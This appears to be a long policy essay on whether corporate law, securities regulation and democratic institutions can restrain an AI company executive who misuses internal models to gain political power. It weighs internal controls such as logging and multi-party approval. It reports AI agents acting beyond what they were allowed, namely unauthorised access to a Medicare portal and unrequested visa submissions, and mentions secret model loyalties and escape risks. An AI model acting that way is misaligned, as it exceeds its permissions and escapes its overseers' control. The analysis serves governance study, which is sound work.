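The agreements could also change. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) stressed that the Foundation keeps its veto over safety matters. But he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal if its structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares. The pressures that reversed Altman's dismissal also remain, because a board that dismissed him again would still have to keep the company's researchers and investors.

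### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its governance so that some directors would answer to people with no financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five such people as trustees, who choose their own successors. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, those directors will fill a majority of the authorised seats.

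The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, but the majority did not last. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors held most of the seats, which meant four of seven. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to a forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, his seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break most ties. The trust kept its right to fill the fourth seat, so it could have restored its majority at any time.

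The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and can only choose directors who might, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, and shareholders get no vote on his dismissal, so sceptics who doubt that these directors could remove him against the shareholders' interests are mostly wrong about the board's formal powers. Four trust appointees could outvote the other three directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they could defend a decision that hurt the share price by citing its public purpose.

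The doubt had some basis, though, while Kreps's seat was empty. If all six directors voted, three votes to dismiss would not have been a majority, and the motion would have failed even though the chief executive's conflict of interest barred him from using his tie-breaking vote. To pass it, the trust's appointees would have needed him to abstain or one of the other directors to vote with them.

The greater difficulty would come after a dismissal. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the structure an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a popular chief executive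 could turn to employees for rescue, as Altman did, and Anthropic's employees would have votes as well as the threat to leave. It is hard to judge from outside how easily they could use those votes, because the trust agreement, which probably contains the mechanism, was not public as of October.

Anthropic's oversight is also not fully independent of its founders. The company's original board chose the first trustees. The safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, would be a natural place to take a complaint about the chief executive. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles director nominations. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed,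 called the reliance on a handful of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Founder control and Delaware's 2025 amendments

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and since then its seven founders have controlled 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They own only about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Outside investors therefore cannot remove the directors the founders elect. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure makes it harder to remove directors by shareholder vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This weakens one of the checks the objection relies on, though shareholders can still sue.

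Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares founder control with his co-founders. The founders hold their votes through a separate company, where each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei has one of the seven votes, so he could lose the shared majority if his co-founders turned against him. This is a real check on his power, but it depends on six people who have worked with him for years.

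Delaware also changed its corporate statute in March 2025. Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders is now enough to protect most deals with controlling shareholders from challenge. The change doesn't help an executive who hides his plan, because nobody has approved it. It could help a controlling founder who openly asked for computing power for a political institute and persuaded a friendly committee to agree.

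The amendments also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which matters more for the campaign against the legislators. Shareholders often inspect records to gather evidence before they sue, but with narrow exceptions, they can now see only formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Minutes would not mention a plan the board had never heard of. Any session logs the company kept would mention it, but a shareholder usually could not see them until a lawsuit was under way.

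### Whom the duties protect

Proponents of internal controls can reply that the law described so far protects shareholders rather than the other people a power grab could harm. Anthropic made a similar point when it created the trust. It wrote that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that the main forms of accountability all push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. It added that the law did not yet restrain AI as it does other industries that can harm outsiders. The company was justifying its own experiment, but its account of shareholders' rights is standard.

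Public benefit status restrains executives less than the name suggests. Directors may weigh the public's interests, but Delaware's statute gives the public no right to enforce them. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to do so, and in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. A power grab mainly harms citizens who own no shares, and it might make the company richer. If it did, shareholders would have little reason to sue, and the executive could argue that he had been loyal to the company.

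Court enforcement of duties also comes late, and a lawsuit is little threat to someone who expects to control the government before the trial. Listed companies have disclosure duties, but the people who prepare the disclosures can't report actions by the chief executive that they don't know about.

Defenders of corporate law have a good answer to the objection that it acts too late, because the duty of oversight applies before anything goes wrong. Directors who make no effort to learn about a central risk can be personally liable. Control over its most capable models is as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. Anthropic's own policy recommends that developers' controls bind the chief executive, so its directors could hardly claim they were unaware of the danger. On this view, existing law already leads boards to adopt sensible controls and leaves them free to choose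 ones that suit the company.

This answer supports some controls better than others. Because liability requires bad faith, a board that set up a modest reporting system and read its reports would probably not be liable, even if the system exempted the chief executive. Judges look for an honest effort to keep the board informed, and they do not prescribe multi-party authorisation or audits for secret loyalties. The duty concerns lawbreaking and harm to the company, so a lawful deception that helped the business might fall outside it. Fan and Nguyen want the law amended to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups, which suggests they think present duties are not enough. The committee in the White House Accord is voluntary.

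The defenders' answer also weakens the objection it is meant to support. If directors meet their duty of oversight by setting up internal controls, those controls are part of how corporate law restrains executives, so the law cannot be a milder substitute for them. The duty most strongly supports logging and a reporting line that bypasses the chief executive, because both give the board information that the executive could otherwise withhold.

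## Whether securities regulation fills the gap

Unlike fiduciary duties, securities law requires a listed company to publish its main risks, requires the chief executive to personally certify its reports, and protects employees who report fraud. Critics of new internal controls can argue that the head of a listed AI developer is already closely scrutinized and could ultimately face prison, so logs and second approvals would add little.

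Securities lawyers do not appear to have made this argument against controls on AI models. It extends a general defence of the disclosure system. In Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, for example, investment strategist Brian Mulberry praised the transparency that American exchanges require of companies selling shares. But he was speaking of investors, and the objection holds only if the same rules also protect everyone else.

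### Disclosure, fraud and Sarbanes-Oxley

Most disclosure duties depend on materiality. The US Supreme Court held in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. Under Basic v. Levinson (1988), judges weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. If exposure of an executive's political scheme would take 5%, or $100 billion, off the value of a $2 trillion company, even a 1% chance of exposure amounts to an expected loss of $1 billion, and investors would probably want to know. But a company does not have to publish every material fact. It must answer the questions on the forms of the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including one about risk factors, and may usually stay silent about anything else.

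Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities. It covers false statements of material fact, half-truths that mislead by leaving something out, and fraudulent schemes. Shareholders who sue must show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the deception, and that it caused their loss. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the part of the rule about misleading statements. The ban on insider trading comes mainly from the same rule. It would apply to an executive who bought shares because he knew what an unreleased model could do, but someone seeking political power would not need to trade shares.

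Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee of any fraud, however small, involving managers. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

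Section 404 requires managers to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. At larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch a material error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness" and must disclose it.

Listed companies also must have an audit committee of independent directors, with a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. The act forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud.

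### Listed and private developers in December 2026

Of the five American developers most often counted as frontier companies, only OpenAI is still private. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026 and went public that June, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion. OpenAI has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

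Some securities law applies to OpenAI, because Rule 10b-5 covers private share sales too. The SEC used its anti-fraud powers in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that never went public. But OpenAI publishes no annual report for its chief executive to certify, and section 404 does not apply to it.

Section 404 also does not yet apply in full to the two newcomers, SpaceX and Anthropic. A newly listed company normally gives its first assessment of its controls in its second annual report, which for these two would mean early 2028. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Anthropic's prospectus both list the companies on their covers as non-accelerated filers, which do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Most such filers are small, but these two qualify because they have only just listed. For now, the objection is therefore strongest for Alphabet and Meta.

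### What the filings say about insiders

The filings disclose who controls the companies. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) warned buyers that Musk, the chief executive and chairman, would decide every matter that needs shareholders' approval. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Class B has about 87% of all votes, based on the share counts SpaceX published in October. The overseers of several pension funds pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" the company can dismiss Musk only if he votes against himself. The Council of Institutional Investors, a group that campaigns for equal voting rights, also wrote to SpaceX, objecting that buyers of the company's ordinary shares would have little or no voice (CII, 2026).

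Founders also control the two older companies. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes at Meta above 60%. It puts Larry Page and Sergey Brin's combined share at Alphabet at 90%, but this looks like their share of only the stock that carries ten votes per share, since Alphabet's proxy statements put their voting power at slightly more than half.

At Anthropic, the special share that gives the founders their voting majority carries no right to profits. The prospectus also provides for a class of stock for non-founder employees, with votes on a few matters.

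Disclosure of this kind helps investors decide whether to buy, but it doesn't reduce anyone's control. Investors who dislike Musk's power over SpaceX can avoid the shares, whereas citizens who worry about what he might do with its models have no equivalent choice.

Anthropic's prospectus also covers internal use of models, mainly as a source of accidents. Boston 25 News quotes its warning that research by the company's own models could carry AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a further warning that models could pass flaws to their successors that would be hard to detect or repair. A secret loyalty would spread in a similar way, although the prospectus describes errors rather than sabotage.

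The insiders in CBS News's account might take a job under a false name to get at company secrets, or be pressured by an outsider into handing over sensitive data. In both cases the company is the victim and its leaders are not the threat. An investor could read these warnings without considering that a chief executive might turn the company's models against other people.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds the same slant throughout the risk section, which takes up about 30% of the document. Even the concentration of power in the industry appears as a possible harm to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would account for the harm to everyone else, name the people who supervise the AI, and explain whether they can actually override it. Outsiders would learn much more about internal controls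 from such a statement than from a prospectus, but they would still depend on the company to describe itself honestly.

### Control over accounts and control over models

Sarbanes-Oxley is less similar to the AI proposals than its use of the word "controls" suggests. Section 404 covers the controls that keep a company's accounts reliable. A developer could receive a clean opinion from its auditors even if its chief executive regularly used a guardrail-free model alone.

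The SEC's definition of internal control over financial reporting gives critics some support, because it includes preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of the company's assets. Computing power and model weights are plainly assets. But the definition covers only uses that could have a material effect on the financial statements, and the secret campaign against four legislators used $200,000 of computing time. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, of which $200,000 is about 0.001%. SEC staff warn accountants that a small sum can matter if it conceals a crime, but someone would have to find the crime first, and nothing in the accounts would point to it.

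The word "unauthorised" is also a problem. A law that Congress passed in 1977 to stop companies from hiding bribes requires accounting controls that allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The chief executive is part of management, so a rule of this kind protects the company from a dishonest clerk but lets the chief executive approve his own request, which multi-party authorisation would prevent.

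The SEC has tried to apply the 1977 law to software access. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, and argued among other things that weak passwords and poor access controls breached the duty to keep accounting controls. A federal judge in New York rejected that theory in July 2024, holding that the law concerns financial accounting, and the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is the closest existing test of whether securities law already governs who may use a company's systems.

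Section 302 reaches wider because it requires executives to report fraud by managers, whatever its size, to the audit committee. If the chief executive commits the fraud, however, the requirement depends on the chief executive's own report or on a finance chief who may not know about it.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Protecting staff who speak up is therefore probably one of the most valuable parts of securities regulation. An engineer who found the files on the legislators would be safer reporting the stolen computing time than the faked letters from constituents. Faking letters does not defraud shareholders, so she could not be sure of protection if she reported it.

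### When other misconduct becomes securities fraud

Fraud suits give defenders of securities law a stronger argument than the accounting rules do. Shareholders regularly bring these suits over misconduct that has nothing to do with accounts. The company does something harmful and hides it, the share price falls when the news comes out, and investors sue over earlier statements that made things look better than they were. Shareholders have brought such suits over oil spills, unsafe aircraft and sexual harassment.

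Two of the best examples involve frontier developers. Facebook, now Meta, learned in 2015 that someone had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years, it told investors in its filings that data might be misused, although it knew this had already happened. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle. Alphabet's managers found a flaw in the Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data. They kept quiet about it in 2018, while the company reported no material change in its risks in its filings. Alphabet settled with shareholders for $350 million in 2024.

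The Facebook case is especially relevant because the harm was partly political and most of the people it affected owned no shares. If directors at a developer such as Anthropic learned that an executive had misused a model in a power grab, but kept describing such misuse as only a possibility, they could face the same charge. That threat gives a board a reason to investigate rumours and, up to a point, to keep logs.

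Yet in both cases, companies were punished for what they told investors about the harm. A developer whose filings were accurate, or vague enough, would have been safe. Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings give it some protection, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger it has described at length, unless the harm has already happened. Both cases also took years. The Supreme Court was still dealing with a shareholder suit against Facebook in November 2024, almost nine years after the company learned of the misuse.

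The share price also has to fall before shareholders have a loss to sue over. An event in October 2026, though unrelated to AI models, shows how the public can be harmed without investors losing money. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered SpaceX to slow a military satellite service in Ukraine, which hampered Ukrainian drones. Musk has denied responsibility for the slowdown, according to AP's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX reports a profit*. SpaceX announced strong earnings the same day, and its shares rose 7.5% in late trading. The earnings probably explain the rise, so we can't tell how investors reacted to the allegation. But even if the allegation were true, shareholders would have had no loss to sue over that evening. They would also have none if a power grab made the company richer.

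The defenders rely most on class actions, in which many investors sue together, and SpaceX's bylaws ban them. SpaceX also became the first large company to list with a rule requiring shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration, which the SEC decided to allow on 17 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) reads the class-action ban as applying in arbitration and in every court. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* considers it uncertain whether the ban will survive for claims about the original share offering.

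Class actions matter because private suits recover far more than the regulator does. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO asks investors to surrender more than they realize* puts settlements in 2024 at $3.7 billion, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. The law firm represents investors, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is more than tenfold.

SpaceX's ban does not cover suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. But Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a company bar those suits by anyone who holds less than 3% of its shares, and SpaceX has done so. At October's closing price of $147.79, 3% of the shares, counting both classes of stock, was worth about $60 billion. SpaceX's shareholders therefore have fewer means of holding the man in control to account than shareholders of the other developers do, even though he has more control than any one person has at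 those companies.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and achieved

Sarbanes-Oxley does not control who uses an AI model, but it is probably the best-studied attempt to force internal controls on reluctant executives. In 2003 the SEC estimated that section 404 would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee for checking the controls. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surveyed companies were large and their managers had reason to complain, but the SEC had clearly expected much lower costs.

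Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured the effect more carefully by comparing companies just above and just below the section's size threshold. From late 2004 the section applied to companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million, while smaller ones had another three years. Companies near the threshold are otherwise much alike, so differences between the two groups are probably due to the law. Iliev found that compliance nearly doubled audit fees. It also made companies report their profits more cautiously, which suggests that the controls left less room to exaggerate them. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of these small companies. These findings cover only companies near the threshold in the law's first years, and do not show how the law affected very large companies.

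The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. Larger companies spend more in total, but much of the audit work is the same whatever the company's size.

Costs fell after regulators allowed auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the riskiest controls. An SEC study two years later found that the average cost for companies with a full audit had dropped from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. In 2025 GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, at companies that had just lost their exemption from the auditor's check.

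Evidence of benefits is thinner. GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts more often than companies whose auditors checked the controls. Exempt companies are also smaller and often less well run, which could explain part of the difference.

This record offers considerable support for internal controls. American companies adapted within a few years, partly because regulators cut the least useful work, even though executives had predicted ruin. A fixed cost of a few million dollars would be negligible for a developer with Anthropic's revenue. The law also targeted the right people, since a 2010 study for COSO, the body whose framework most companies use for their controls, examined 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud and found that the SEC had named the chief executive or chief financial officer in 89% of them.

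Critics can use the same numbers. The first official estimate was far too low, and estimates of what AI controls would cost may be too low as well. If a law imposed the controls on every developer, the fixed cost would burden small developers most and could drive them out, leaving the few companies whose power worries proponents. Besides paying audit fees, AI companies would lose some of their researchers' time.

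Personal certification has a mixed record too. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the new certification rules, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. A judge in a civil case later held him liable for nearly $2.9 billion. His signature did not prove what he knew, and a record of what he had done might have helped the prosecutors more.

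Researchers could evaluate Sarbanes-Oxley only because companies correct their accounts often enough for the corrections to be counted. Nobody has a comparable count of attempted power grabs, so a company that adopted the AI controls could measure what the controls cost within a year but might never learn what they had prevented.

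## Whether democratic institutions are check enough

Unlike securities law, which mainly protects investors, the state is supposed to protect everyone. Its police and army could stop an executive who tried to seize power. Legislatures and courts can compel him to hand over documents and testify, and journalists can publish what his staff tell them. Coups are also very rare in rich, long-standing democracies. A defender of these institutions can therefore argue that a power grab by an AI company would almost certainly fail, so logs and second approvals would burden thousands of researchers for hardly any extra safety. If so, the controls would fail the last part of the proportionality test, which is whether the benefit justifies the burden.

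Political scientists do not seem to have used the record on coups to argue against controls on AI models. But Davidson accepts the premises such an argument would rest on. He told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that mature democracies are fairly robust to military coups and that companies have rarely staged coups.

### How democracies fall

In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. More than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and under 3% were in Europe. Wealth appears to matter a great deal. In 2005, the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above Argentina's in 1975, which was $6,055 in 1985 prices, or roughly $18,000 today. Thirty-five democracies had spent a total of about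 1,000 years above that level, while about 70 had collapsed in poorer countries.

Even a thousand years without a failure leaves some room for doubt. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a thousand years, that is 0.3% a year, or almost 9% over 30 years. The true risk may be far lower. But one year in a stable country is much like the next, so the evidence is weaker than a thousand independent trials would be.

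Powell and Thyne counted only attempts by soldiers and other elites within the state, so the head of a company would not appear in their data even if he had succeeded. The corporate precedents that Davidson mentions involve rich American companies acting in very poor countries, including a fruit company that arranged a military coup. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take power. He suggested that such a company would have needed the cooperation of soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and of rival suppliers. If one or two AI companies came to supply an army of autonomous weapons, they would need neither.

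Elected leaders now do more damage to democracies than generals do. *A Third Wave of Autocratization Is Here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) attributes about 70% of cases in the wave of democratic decline that began in the mid-1990s to gradual erosion by leaders who came to office legally. Davidson describes the usual method, in which a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then changes the law to concentrate his own power. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before this happened there.

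Age and wealth protect democracies less well against this danger. Milan Svolik found in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015) that democracies eventually become much safer from coups but not from takeovers by their own leaders. Hungary is well above Przeworski's income threshold, yet in 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, stopped classifying it as a democracy after ten years under Viktor Orbán.

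The rarity of coups is therefore good evidence that a chief executive could not have taken over a rich democracy by force with the means available until now. It is much weaker evidence that an executive could not help an elected leader dismantle the checks on the leader's power.

### Inquiries and orders in 2026

Governments did a good deal to restrain AI companies in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It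 requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

Congress also questioned OpenAI, with mixed results. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, began investigating OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation and allowed access to only one week of data on the operation.

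House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath. But they were in the minority, and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a further letter, the Office of Representative Casar called the reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs. Legislators can compel evidence only if whoever controls the chamber or the committee wants to.

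That control changes hands, which is a strength of elected institutions. In December, senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the smuggling of its chips to China. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes Republicans breaking openly with President Trump, who had insisted on Huang's reinstatement. Senate Democrats, who will be in the majority in the next Congress, promised to continue the questioning.

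The European Union has stronger formal powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate.

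The American government's most forceful act took effect within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

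Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic had by then agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, and that lawyers questioned whether export controls could be used in this way. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

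Defenders of the state can fairly say that no internal control has ever stopped a frontier model so quickly. But the order did not restrict the people who most worry proponents of internal controls. An American executive at Anthropic could lawfully have kept using both models while customers and foreign colleagues could not. The government also acted on a weakness that another company had found in a released product, and outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released or shared.

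### The Medicare portal

Governments can act quickly only on what they know. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least six weeks later. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after discovering it.

The agent acted without authorisation, and no executive was using it to gain power, so the case is evidence only of slow detection and slow notice.

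In another case, notice came even later. One of Anthropic's models submitted a visa application through a public form on the State Department's website in May, and 19 more in August. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the company told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. Officials had not processed any of the applications. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new body that coordinates federal AI policy, responded by requiring all AI companies to report such incidents and repair the damage, but its statement mentioned no penalties.

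These agents left traces on government computers, yet the governments still appear to have learned of the agents from the companies. An executive who used a model only to plan, write or analyse would leave no traces on government computers. On this point the evidence supports logging, because public institutions can subpoena records of that use only if the records exist.

### What the statutes require of internal use

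Several laws now deal with models that a company uses only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under all three, frontier developers are expected to plan for and report on the risks of internal use. Illinois has its own frontier AI statute, SB 315.

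California's law has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

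New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Europe, companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to protect their models against insiders as well as outside thieves. But the act mainly covers models placed on the European market, so it is less certain whether it applies to a model that a company never releases.

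Most of these rules are about dangerous models and cover misuse by executives only in passing. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

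The secret campaign against four legislators would not qualify, because nobody dies, property damage is small, and the model has human oversight throughout from the chief executive directing it. The Medicare access would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident either, because most of the categories in that definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Even if it had counted, the 15 days would have started in August, when OpenAI discovered the access, rather than in June.

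The European code comes somewhat closer to addressing power grabs. One of the four risks that every signatory must assess is harmful manipulation, which includes using a model to deceive large populations or important decision-makers. Maheshwari and colleagues also want companies to report signs of insider threats, mostly in confidence to regulators. Confidential reports would inform officials without showing a dishonest employee what the company looks for, but the public would have to rely on those officials.

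Ordinary criminal law applies to executives even where AI statutes have gaps. Hacking, fraud and blackmail are crimes whether or not the offender uses a model. But some offences require at least two people. One is seditious conspiracy, a federal crime that covers plots to overthrow the government by force. An executive whose only helpers were AI systems might not be guilty of it, although prosecutors could charge him with other crimes.

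### Whistleblowers and public promises

California also protects some of the employees who might report an executive. A developer may not punish staff who handle safety risks for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the new law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person. This partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no specific guarantee for reports about the chief executive.

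An engineer outside the safety teams who found the files on the legislators would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. She would be fairly safe if the plan involved hacking, and much less safe if it was deceptive but legal.

The FTC can also enforce some of the voluntary promises companies make, because it can act against a business that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* lists misleading safety claims among the subjects of the agency's current investigation. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over broken privacy promises and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

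The FTC would find it harder to use this power against a chief executive who broke his company's rules on internal access. It would have to show that the rule mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because two employees must approve the use of a model without guardrails. A recommendation to the whole industry, such as Anthropic's on restraining chief executives, is not a promise. The White House Accord adds little, since Trump called it only "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

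California's law offers a better route. Once a large developer writes a control into its published framework, it must follow it, even if no consumer cares about it. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a chief executive could still remove the control, but only publicly. The maximum fine is small, at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

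### Institutions made of people

Proponents of internal controls can accept all this and reply that institutions restrain power only through people who may refuse to cooperate. For example, in South Korea, a rich democracy, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about two and a half hours, 190 legislators gathered there and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it found that the legislators had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders only half-heartedly.

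Defenders of democratic institutions can rightly claim this as a success, but the legislators might never have reached the chamber if the troops had been machines that followed orders. Investigators and prosecutors also need cooperative witnesses, and a largely automated developer would have few.

A leading company might also become too strong for the state to investigate properly. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI research is automated. Armies and police forces might then depend on a single company's systems, or the company might keep its best model to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. These scenarios depend on very rapid progress, which is uncertain, and on competitors falling behind.

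Critics reply that whether a use of power is legitimate is a political question, which voters, legislators and judges should decide in a democracy. In their view, a company that trains its models to refuse "illegitimate" requests, or disciplines staff for making them, is applying its own unelected judgment. The US Defense Department made a related argument in early 2026, when it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and objected to a contractor setting further limits.

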